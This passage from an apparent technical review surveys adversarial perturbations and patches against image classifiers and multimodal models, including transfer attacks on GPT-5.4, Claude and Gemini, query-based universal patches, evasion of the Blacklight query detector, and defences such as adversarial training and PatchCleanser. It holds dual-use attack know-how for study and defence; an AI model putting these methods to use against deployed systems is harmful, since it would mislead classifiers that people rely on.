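Comparing these rates with the earlier ones doesn't show whether closed models have become more resistant. FOA-Attack's success rate fell from 93.0% on GPT-4o to 27.3% on GPT-5.4, but the later test also used different images and a stricter threshold. The new method beat FOA-Attack by 16 to 26 points on the same models, so universal perturbations probably trail the best per-image attacks by more than the comparison with FOA-Attack suggests.

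The two studies' results for Claude are harder to reconcile. FOA-Attack succeeded on 18.0% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one study and on 49.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other, even though the second study used a stricter threshold. Claude was the hardest of the three companies' models to steer in the first study and the easiest in the second. The difference may come from the models, the pictures or the way each study prepared them. Whatever the cause, the universal pattern's 15.9% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a poor guide to how well it would work on later versions.

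Training on an ensemble seems to matter as much here as it does for classifiers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three encoders with one, the attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Letting the victim model reason before answering did not consistently protect it. With reasoning turned on, the attack success rate was 46.1% on GPT-5.4, 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, all within three percentage points of the rates without it. The researchers suggest that the perturbation corrupts what the model perceives before any reasoning begins. A model reasoning from the wrong features has little evidence that they are wrong unless the question or the rest of the conversation conflicts with them.

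There is less evidence on how well universal patterns work against recent models. Lu and colleagues tested the closed models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither they nor Yuan and colleagues tested the flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released by October 2026, so the success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are for models several generations old.

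## Which held-out models resist, and what do defences change?

How a developer trained a network can affect its resistance to transfer as much as its architecture does. The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. The usual objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

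In the inner maximisation, the developer attacks the network by looking for perturbations within the budget that raise the loss on each batch of images as much as possible. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights $w$ so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Over many batches, the network learns to rely less on patterns that a small change in the pixels can reverse.

### Why control disappears before errors do

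Adversarial training limits how far a small perturbation can move the network's scores. Suppose a perturbation can change the difference between any two labels' scores by at most 3 points, and a photograph scores 9 for "beagle", 7 for "basset hound" and 1 for "toaster". The perturbation could change the top label to "basset hound", which is 2 points behind, but not to "toaster", which is 8 points behind. A universal perturbation targeting "toaster" would work only if that label were close behind the top one on almost every image.

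The ImageNet-Patch results fit this account, since the patches almost never produced the target label on adversarially trained networks but still lowered their accuracy. A related defence gives similar results for faint noise. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that targeted universal noise lowers the entropy of a network's deep layers. They compute the entropy of layer $l$ as

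$$H_l = -\sum_k p_l(k)\log p_l(k)$$

where $p_l(k)$ is the share of unit $k$ after a softmax over the layer's activations. Four units with equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while one unit with 97% and three with 1% each give 0.17. Low entropy therefore means that a few units dominate.

The method perturbs clean images to lower this entropy, then fine-tunes the network to label the perturbed images correctly. It uses at most 5% of the training data, and the defender does not need to compute any universal perturbations. The table gives percentages for three ImageNet networks before and after fine-tuning.

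| Network | Target success, before → after | Accuracy under the pattern, before → after | Accuracy without a pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.4 → 0.2 | 13.4 → 61.7 | 71 |
| VGG-19 | 70.1 → 7.7 | 6.7 → 43.1 | 66 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.4 → 0.4 | 19.5 → 54.9 | 66 |

The attacker loses nearly all control over the label, but the noise still lowers the repaired networks' accuracy by 9 to 23 points. The repair itself lowers accuracy on clean images by 2 to 4 points. These experiments assume the attacker has the network's weights, so they do not measure transfer. An attacker who knew of the repair would compute a new pattern on the repaired network, which would be a harder test of the repair than a pattern stored beforehand.

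### Transfer attacks on adversarially trained networks

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks. Nine are pure transfer attacks and four query the victim model. All 13 are untargeted, and only one, the 2016 method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, produces a universal perturbation.

Their first experiment compared an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They used 5,000 images and a budget of 4, much smaller than in most of the transfer experiments above. The table shows the fooling rates, in percent, for five of the attacks.

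| Attack | Queries the victim? | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | no | 90.1 | 2.9 |
| TREMBA | yes | 89.6 | 3.6 |
| BASES | yes | 81.1 | 2.8 |
| Square | yes, without a surrogate | 79.0 | 16.1 |
| Universal perturbation | no | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The two figures for the universal perturbation come from slightly different surrogates. At this budget, the perturbation hardly affected even the ordinary network, so the comparison provides little evidence about the defence. In another test, apparently with a budget of 16, the universal perturbation changed 70.9% of the ordinary network's predictions and 9.9% of the adversarially trained network's. Running the attacks for up to five times as many steps made little difference.

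Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine defended networks. Four of them, two ConvNeXts and two Swins, had undergone adversarial training with extensive pre-training and data augmentation. No pure transfer attack from an ordinary surrogate fooled any of these four on more than 1.2% of images. Larger versions of the same design were no more resistant.

Another defence combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second among the defended networks against a strong white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suggest that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. White-box resistance is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to resistance against transfer.

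The benchmark contains no target success rates, so a perturbation optimised for a chosen label would need its own test. Some targeted attacks succeed against hardened networks. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes a targeted generator, trained on Inception v3, that succeeded on an average of 62.3% of images across six "robustly trained" networks, compared with 28.6% for an earlier method. "Robustly trained" can also mean trained against ordinary image changes such as blur, so the result does not show that strong adversarial training fails against targeted attacks.

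### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also use a defended model as a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with an adversarially trained Wide ResNet in place of an ordinary one, and added a robust Swin to the ensembles. This lowered the fooling rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points, but raised it against robust victims by about 6. The rate on a robust Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2% for GHOST, a transfer attack that varies the surrogate's internal connections, and from 1.3% to 12.6% for BASES, which also uses queries.

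The gain was not consistent for the universal perturbation or for LGV. The researchers also found that the gradients of robust networks were more similar to one another than to those of ordinary networks, even across quite different architectures. Attacks should transfer better from surrogates whose gradients resemble the victim's, which helps explain why it matters that the surrogates' training matches the victim's.

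Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the same question with more models. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions of each. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with both versions of each. They computed a separate untargeted perturbation, with a budget of 16, for each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack, MIG, follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table shows the victims' average accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean better transfer.

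| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The first row shows that the two groups of victims start from different accuracies, and the adversarially trained victims make many mistakes even without an attack. Perturbations trained on ordinary surrogates lower these victims' accuracy by only 16 points, compared with 51 points for perturbations trained on adversarially trained surrogates.

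These victims were only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them against perturbations with a budget of 2, then attacked them with a budget of 16. Their accuracy of 13.2% does not show that a network trained against larger perturbations would fail in the same way. Djilani and colleagues used a budget of 4 against much more robust victims, and their best attack had a fooling rate of less than 13%.

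Against ordinary victims, adversarially trained surrogates worked slightly better than ordinary ones in Awad and colleagues' experiment, but much worse in Djilani and colleagues'. The surrogates' degree of robustness may explain the difference. A mildly robust surrogate may keep the attacker from relying on patterns peculiar to one network, while still being easy to fool. A strongly robust surrogate resists nearly every perturbation with a budget of 4, so the attacker may learn little from it. However, the studies also used different attacks, and neither varied the surrogate's robustness alone.

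Awad and colleagues looked for the cause by mapping which pixels influenced the networks' predictions. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Perturbations that disrupt an object's shape should therefore affect more networks than those that disrupt a texture that one network relies on. The maps cover only a few examples and do not test this prediction directly.

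If this explanation is right, a developer who publishes a robust model protects its users but also gives attackers a better surrogate, especially against other robust models. Awad and colleagues call this an "ecosystem" risk and propose that evaluations also measure how well perturbations computed on a robust model transfer to other models. They released all their models and code. Keeping such models private would deny attackers the surrogate but make the defence harder for other researchers to check.

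Both studies used untargeted attacks. The closest evidence for targeted attacks comes from Labarbarie and colleagues' patches, which worked well against older convolutional networks when optimised on adversarially trained surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained has reason to include both robust and ordinary surrogates, as Zheng and colleagues do.

### Two early forms of adversarial training

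Early adversarial training on ImageNet used single-step attacks because they took little compute. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could make a network look more robust than it was. Training left the network with a loss surface that curved sharply around each image, so a single gradient step pointed in a poor direction. Perturbations computed on another network avoided this problem. An adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack computed on its own weights, but 36.3% under one transferred from an ordinary Inception v4.

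To fix this, they added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, which the network in training could not weaken by distorting its own loss surface. They measured the highest error rate over 20 transfer attacks from networks not used in the training. For Inception-ResNet v2, it was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the new method. The error rate on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%.

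The network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of the 2017 NIPS contest. But in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that later transfer attacks had become much stronger. The best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 22% with a budget of 16. The original tests had used almost the same budget, so the lower accuracy came from better attacks. By 2020, they regarded adversarial training with multi-step attacks as the better defence.

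Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained networks against a single shared perturbation:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(w;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

The maximum now stands outside the sum, so one $\delta$ has to harm all the images. The method carries this perturbation from batch to batch and updates it once per batch, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. On ImageNet with a budget of 10, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The researchers computed new perturbations on the hardened network, so the test included an attacker who has the network's weights.

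The protection did not extend well to other attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 91.8% accuracy under universal perturbations but only 17.2% under white-box per-image perturbations. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, also found that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others, which leaves the trained network unevenly protected. They trained with a separate perturbation for each class instead, and report better accuracy both with and without an attack. As Sun and colleagues point out, most of this work concerned untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show how well such training stops an attacker from choosing the label.

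### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into regions and can combine information from distant ones at every layer. The table shows how much this difference reduces transfer. It gives the percentage points of accuracy that the victim models lost, averaged over Awad and colleagues' individual pairs of models.

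| Surrogate → victim | Both ordinary | Robust surrogate, ordinary victim | Ordinary surrogate, robust victim | Both robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 50 | 55 | 17 | 55 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 31 | 49 | 13 | 49 |
| Transformer → convolutional | 36 | 43 | 14 | 40 |
| Transformer → transformer | 50 | 44 | 20 | 61 |

When both networks were ordinary, the attack was about 14 to 19 points weaker if the surrogate and victim had different architectures. An attack made with an adversarially trained convolutional surrogate harmed the ordinary transformer almost as much as one made with an ordinary transformer. But attacks made with an ordinary surrogate did little damage to a robust victim even when the architectures matched, so in this experiment a difference in training protected the victim more than a difference in architecture.

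The results for transformers rest on one small surrogate and one larger victim from the same ViT family, and the last row covers a single pair. Accuracy after the attack also varied widely among the convolutional victims. With an ordinary MobileNet as the surrogate, the recent convolutional network EfficientNetV2-L and the transformer ViT-B/16 both kept 60.35% accuracy, from almost equal clean accuracies, while DenseNet-201 kept 27%. Part of the apparent gap between architectures may therefore come from the size or training of newer networks.

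The same caution applies to Labarbarie and colleagues' targeted patches. Those trained on older convolutional networks controlled ConvNeXt no more often than they controlled transformers, even though ConvNeXt is also convolutional.

A surrogate of a quite different kind can still produce targeted universal noise that works on ordinary classifiers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, describe UnivIntruder, which uses a single CLIP model and photographs from outside the victim's training set. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$ and a target $t$, it raises the similarity

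$$\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta)-E_I(x),\ E_T(t)-E_T(y)\big)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The perturbation should move the image's features in the same direction as the change from the old label's text to the target's. Using differences reduces the influence of whatever the training photographs happen to show. The method also compares the target with the victim's other labels, which the attacker has to know, and applies random changes of scale, rotation and position.

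The attack reached target success rates of up to 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10 against victim models with ordinary training. This is much stronger evidence for targeted universal noise than the "sea lion" patterns provided. However, these are the highest rates among the models Xu and colleagues tested, so they show how well the attack can work against a vulnerable classifier but are little evidence of how well it works against the most resistant ones.

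### Changing the image before classification

A developer can alter the network's input instead of the network itself. JPEG compression and smoothing remove fine detail, random resizing and padding shift the perturbation out of alignment, and a denoising network estimates the clean picture. These methods are usually easy to add, but they aren't guaranteed to work.

In the NIPS contest, a high average accuracy could hide a defence's weakness against particular attacks. The winning defence, a denoiser, averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. Another team randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. Some of those attacks had used the weights that Tramèr and colleagues published for the network, but the attackers may not have known about the random step.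 The contest scored defences only on attacked images, so it didn't separately measure how much accuracy they lost on unaltered ones.

Smoothing also fails to stop some targeted attacks. In *Dual-Flow*, the generator trained on Inception v3 made DenseNet-121 give the target label on 53.0% of images after Gaussian smoothing, compared with 28.3% for the earlier method. The generator adapts its noise to each image, so a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, might do worse.

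Much of the protection from preprocessing depends on the attacker not knowing which steps the developer uses, because an attacker who knows them can include them in the optimisation. Smoothing is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. Random resizing can be averaged over, just as patch attackers average over positions. Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers who knew of a cleaning network had easily defeated such defences with per-image perturbations. Djilani and colleagues cite *Preprocessors Matter*, a 2023 study of query attacks. Unknown preprocessing made those attacks about seven times less effective, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcame the defence.

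### Detecting or masking a patch

A patch is confined to one region, so a defence can try to find that region and neutralise it. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) does this for vision transformers by separating suspicious tokens, the pieces into which the network divides an image, and applying random transformations to them. With this defence, ViT-B/16 kept 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet under Brown and colleagues' patch attack, 79.2% under LaVAN and 77.2% under GDPA. The paper reports minimal loss of accuracy on clean images. Like other detection methods, it offers no guarantee. None of the three attacks was designed to evade it, and an attacker who knew how it chose tokens could train a patch to look less suspicious.

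A certified defence instead proves that no patch up to a given size can change the prediction on a particular image. PatchCleanser, described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), does this with masks that blank out part of the image. The developer chooses the masks so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker places it.

1. The defence applies each mask separately and classifies the results. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
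2. If they disagree, the defence takes each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one.
3. If the predictions for such an image stay the same under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If no image passes this test, it returns the majority label.

If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, the defence returns the correct label whatever the patch contains. Masking the patch gives the correct label, and adding a second mask does not change it. A masked image with a wrong minority label fails the second test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. This holds for both targeted and untargeted patches, even if the attacker knows the weights, the masks and the procedure.

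On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. According to the survey, the clean accuracy is comparable to that of the best undefended classifiers. The other 37.9% lack a guarantee, but an attacker would not necessarily succeed on all of them.

How many images PatchCleanser can certify depends heavily on how well the network handles masked pictures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two networks, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The test took 666 passes through the network for each image, to try 36 masks singly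 and in pairs.

The paper also tested real patches, optimised against the undefended networks. Accuracy under them was 80.9% and 85.7% with the improved defence, compared with 72.8% and 74.6% with the original PatchCleanser. Unlike these accuracies, the certified percentages also cover patches designed to defeat the defence.

The certified patch sizes are smaller than those in the main transfer experiments. *CertMask* (2025) evaluates patches of up to 3% of an ImageNet picture, and *MRCert* (2026) evaluates patches of up to 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2%. The patches in ImageNet-Patch covered about 5%, and those of Labarbarie and colleagues covered 10% to 16%. A certificate for a 2% patch does not apply to patches that large. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object, so the network will usually classify fewer pictures correctly under every pair of masks.

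## Does keeping the weights secret protect a model?

Keeping a model's weights secret stops attackers from computing its gradients. Some argue that this offers little protection, because attackers can train a universal perturbation on public models instead. Such a perturbation makes the secret model output the attacker's chosen label more often than chance, and once one person has computed it, anyone can copy it. On this view, secrecy makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't prevent them.

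Public surrogates are plentiful for everyday photographs, but a surrogate helps only if it resembles the victim. Suya and colleagues warn that suitable pretrained models may not exist in other fields, especially security-critical ones. Someone attacking a medical-image classifier, for example, may have nothing closer than a model trained on ImageNet. An attacker who can query the victim can instead train a surrogate on its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), cites researchers who trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to evade the real one.

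Beating chance is also a low bar when there are 1,000 labels. The ImageNet-Patch patches succeeded on only 1.7% of images on MobileNet, even though that is 17 times the chance rate. Whether this is useful depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can upload 10,000 pictures unnoticed would get about 170 successes on average, while someone with one chance to place a sticker would almost certainly fail.

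A shared patch need not look like an attack. Brown and colleagues disguised one as a tie-dyed peace sign, which people who notice it may take for art, and it kept much of its effect. Once a patch is shared, further attempts take almost no effort, but they are not independent, because a pattern that has no effect on a particular model fails for everyone who tries it on that model. The developer can also download the patch and test or retrain the model on it.

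### How much secrecy is worth

The main evidence that secrecy helps is that attacks succeed far more often on surrogates than on held-out models. The ImageNet-Patch patches, for instance, averaged 43% on surrogates and 4% on other networks. But these averages come from different networks, and the surrogates may simply have been easier to fool. A fairer comparison keeps the victim fixed and changes only the attacker's access:

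$$\text{value of secrecy} = \mathrm{TSR}_{\text{with the weights}} - \mathrm{TSR}_{\text{without them}}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested "sea lion" patterns from several networks on VGG-16. The pattern computed on VGG-16 itself succeeded on 82.9% of images, the one from VGG-19 on 44.5%, and the best pattern from another family on 1.6%. Keeping VGG-16's weights secret would therefore lower the success rate by 38 percentage points for an attacker who had VGG-19, and by 81 points for one with no VGG network. Each pattern came from a single network, so training on a good ensemble might make both reductions smaller.

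Subtracting the attack's success rate without the weights from its success rate with them also shows how much protection a developer would lose if the weights leaked. If attacks succeed on 80% of images with the weights and 2% without them, nearly all the protection comes from secrecy. If the rates are 5% and 2%, the model hardly depends on secrecy. The transfer rate is 2% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Pintor and colleagues describe their transfer test as approximate and say that attacking the model directly measures its robustness more accurately.

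An attacker can also learn about a model's weights or architecture without a leak, by querying the model. NIST includes this method, called model extraction, in its list of attacks.

### Ten perturbations against one victim

The ten ImageNet-Patch patches averaged 9.0% on GoogLeNet. Each patch has a different target, so an attacker who wants the label "banana" can use only one of them. Suppose instead that an attacker has ten perturbations for the same label, also averaging 9% on the victim. If each were an independent try on one image, the chance that at least one would work is

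$$1-(1-0.09)^{10} = 0.61$$

An average of 9% is not enough to justify this calculation, which also assumes that every perturbation works equally well and that one failing does not change the chance that the others will fail. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average.

| How the ten perturbations behave | One picked blindly | All ten tried on one image | The best one, used on new images |
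|---|---|---|---|
| Each works on 9% of images, independently | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| All work on the same 9% of images | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| One works on 90% of images, nine never work | 9% | 90% | 90% |

The average only tells us that trying all ten on one image succeeds between 9% and 90% of the time.

In the last case, an attacker with no feedback who picks one perturbation and uses it on 100 images has a 10% chance of about 90 successes and a 90% chance of none. An attacker who sees the victim's answers can test the perturbations in turn on fresh images until one produces the target label. This takes about seven queries on average and raises the success rate on later images from 9% to 90%. In the other two cases, the same queries would not raise the success rate on later images, because no perturbation is better than the rest.

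A few queries are therefore most valuable when the attacker has prepared several perturbations and their effects on the victim differ widely. The attacker can query the victim without an official interface, for example by uploading a picture and seeing whether a filter removes it. In an example from Suya and colleagues, however, the attacker sends malware to someone whose computer checks it with a classifier, and never learns the result.

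Hiding the model's confidence scores may not help much. Suya and colleagues compared targeted per-image attacks that could make up to 100,000 queries. Their own attack, which used the probability of the top label, beat the previous best attack with the same information, but an attack that used only the label usually did even better.

### Building a universal patch from the victim's answers

An attacker with more queries can compute the universal perturbation on the victim itself, without any surrogate. Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, did this using only predicted labels. Their method, HardBeat, works as follows:

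1. It tries random patches at random positions on a set of images, and keeps the position and pattern that most often produce the target label.
2. At each later step, it starts from the current patch, one of the best earlier patches, or a mixture of two good ones.
3. It makes small random changes to the patch, submits the results to the victim, and uses the answers to estimate which direction would help.

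For one image and $b$ random changes $u_1,\dots,u_b$, the estimated direction is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}(y_j-\bar y)\,u_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if change $j$ produced the target label and −1 if it did not, and $\bar y$ is the average. The patch moves towards changes that worked and away from those that didn't. HardBeat combines the directions from all the images, and gives more weight to images on which the patch is improving.

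Each patch had to make the model label images of one class as another, such as frogs as dogs, which is easier than forcing one label on images of every class. The patches covered 4.8% of the image. For most models, Tao and colleagues used 100 images and 50,000 queries per patch, but for traffic signs (GTSRB) they used 50 images and 25,000 queries. The table shows how many pairs of classes exceeded each success rate.

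| Model | Class pairs tested | Above 90% | Above 50% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90 | 7 | 25 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90 | 12 | 26 | 48 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet18 | 90 | 4 | 34 | 74 |
| STL-10, GoogLeNet | 90 | 12 | 35 | 58 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 200 | 20 | 49 | 92 |

An average would hide how much success varied between patches on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18. Seven patches worked almost every time, while 30 worked on at most 10% of images. For pairs where HardBeat had almost no success, attacks that used the weights also had limited success. Keeping the weights secret added little protection for those pairs because the classifier itself was resistant to the changes.

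Tao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers through two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, and attacked them through the services' prediction interfaces. They used only ten images and 240 queries per patch, enough to test 24 versions of a patch on all ten images. Average success was 74% on both services, and individual pairs ranged from 54% to 93%. The classifiers were not in public use, but neither service gave the researchers the weights.

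The experiment tested only ten pairs on each service, probably some of the easier ones. Of the 20 patches, 13 had success rates above 70% after 240 queries. On the local SVHN ResNet18, only 14 of 90 pairs exceeded 70% after 50,000 queries. The commercial classifiers may also have been easier to fool. The experiment shows that 240 queries can be enough for some labels, but not that they are enough for a label chosen in advance.

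A developer can look for suspicious queries, but attackers can disguise them. A defence called Blacklight flags queries that closely resemble earlier ones. When Tao and colleagues added random noise to their images, Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of the queries on average, and the attack on Clarifai still had an average success rate of 70%. A strict limit on the number of queries would be harder to evade, although an attacker with several accounts might still get around it.

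### Newer query attacks, and combining queries with transfer

Other researchers have continued to develop attacks that query the victim model. *You Only Query Once* (2021) builds universal perturbations with as few queries per image as possible. *BB-Patch* (2024) trains a printable patch by estimating the victim's loss from its outputs, and reports that the patch also transfers to other architectures. In its example, a driver-monitoring system classifies a distracted driver as driving safely when the patch is in view. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses only the victim's top label and at least one real image of the target class, without a surrogate model. It attacks one image at a time, so the attacker has to query the victim again for each new image.

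A universal attack needs those queries only once. NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If attacking each image separately took 1,000 queries, a universal patch that took 50,000 would save queries after 50 images. The saving could come sooner for targeted attacks, which can need many more queries per image, since NIST's figure is not specific to them.

| | Zero-query transfer | Universal attack with queries |
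|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | public models similar to the victim | the victim's answers |
| Cost | computation on the surrogates | from a few hundred to 50,000 queries in HardBeat's tests |
| Does the attacker know whether it works? | not before using it | yes, from the answers |
| What a developer can limit | similarity to public models | number of queries, and to some extent the detail in the answers |

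An attacker can also combine surrogates with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The surrogates can give the search a better start, or the attacker can use the queries to make the surrogates more like the victim. Pintor and colleagues suggest using their ready-made patches as starting points for other attacks.

Starting from a transferred patch could help where HardBeat fails. On the hardest pairs, none of HardBeat's random changes produced the target label, so the model's answers didn't show which changes helped. A transferred patch that works on even 2% of images would sometimes produce that label. However, starting from a picture of the target class did not solve the problem, and some pairs may have no effective patch of that size.

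### Victims built on a public encoder

Many developers start from a public image encoder and train a small classifier, called a head, on its features. They may keep the finished model secret, but an attacker can download the encoder and compute gradients through most of the network.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, use this to impose a chosen class without knowing the victim's labels. The attacker picks a target picture $x_t$ and computes a perturbation that makes the encoder $E$ produce almost the same features for another picture $x$. For a secret head $F$, the aim is

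$$E(x+\delta)\approx E(x_t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(E(x+\delta)) = F(E(x_t))$$

If the features were exactly equal, every head would give both pictures the same label, so keeping the head secret would offer no protection. In practice the features differ slightly, and a head with a boundary between them can still give the pictures different labels. The attacker also relies on the victim to label the target picture correctly. If the victim labels a picture of a horse "cow", it will label the perturbed images "cow" too, and Lei and colleagues would count that as a success.

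They tested ten encoders, all pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average percentage of images that received the target's label.

| Attacker's training images | Victim's task: CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 60.8 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 97.7 |

The attack worked best when the attacker's images resembled the victim's. Otherwise, its success rate varied widely between encoders, from 21% to 98% when the attacker had CIFAR-10 images and the victim classified animals. The encoders were small and each task had only ten labels, so the rates may be lower for larger systems.

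Lei and colleagues train a generator that adapts the noise to each image, so these perturbations are not universal. They argue that one shared perturbation often fails because images differ so much. But the stored X-Transfer patterns, which are shared across images, made unseen CLIP encoders match 57% of ImageNet pictures to the attacker's text.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, did compute universal noise and patches on public encoders, but only to cause errors. Noise trained on CIFAR-10 images succeeded on 57% to 94% of images across 14 encoders when the victim's task was also CIFAR-10, and on 30% to 72% when it was STL-10. Neither study tested whether a fixed pattern could impose a chosen label on these victims.

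A developer can recover some secrecy by fine-tuning the encoder, which changes its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning could restore the correct label if a perturbation had moved an image only just outside its class, so they trained their perturbation to push images much further from their original features. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers a developer who had no control over the original training but can change the weights and architecture afterwards. Fine-tuning may still leave the victim closer to the public encoder than to any other surrogate, so a developer should test how much protection it gives.

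The attacker's knowledge of the original training also matters. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) distinguishes attackers linked to the encoder's provider, who have both the encoder and its training data, from outsiders, who have only the encoder and unrelated images. Zhou and colleagues found that an outsider can still cause many errors.

### How NIST treats transfer

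The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy lists transfer as one way to attack a model when access to it is limited, alongside attacks that query it for scores or labels. The attacker can train a surrogate model on the victim's answers or use an ensemble of surrogates without querying the victim. According to NIST, transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the victim itself is and how complex the surrogate is.

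NIST's discussion of transfer gives no success rates and does not distinguish errors that produce the attacker's chosen label from other errors. NIST also cites the universal perturbations of 2016, which were untargeted, as evidence that different networks have similar decision boundaries.

NIST considers adversarial training, certified methods such as randomised smoothing, and formal verification the most promising defences, and does not include keeping the weights secret among them. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. NIST also recommends testing a new defence against attacks designed to defeat it, and says the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge of a system is to measure how it performs in the worst case.

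### What a developer should measure

To find out how much a model's robustness depends on keeping its weights secret, its developer can attack it both with and without the weights, using the same perturbation budget or patch size. The attacks without the weights should use surrogates that vary in their similarity to the model, from the public encoder it was built from or the same architecture trained on similar data to different architectures trained on other images. The developer should report results for similar and dissimilar surrogates separately, because an average over both depends on how many of each the test includes.

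The test also needs many target labels. If 5% of labels are easy to impose, ten labels chosen at random will include none of them 60% of the time, while 100 will include none only 0.6% of the time. The developer should test each of the labels that would do the most harm, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, with several perturbations.

The developer should report each perturbation's success rate as well as the overall average. They can estimate what an attacker could gain from feedback by choosing the best perturbation on one set of images and measuring its success rate on another. Repeating the test with 10, 240 and several thousand queries would show how quickly the protection disappears. Suya and colleagues also recommend giving attacks equal time rather than equal numbers of steps, because comparing by steps can understate the success rates of faster attacks.

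Physical tests matter if attackers can only place objects in front of a camera. Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, so a test at one angle could miss an attack or make it look too reliable. The developer should test at different distances and angles, and with different lighting and cameras. If users can upload image files, the digital result is the relevant one.

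The test should also include simple alterations, which require neither the model's weights nor a surrogate. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.
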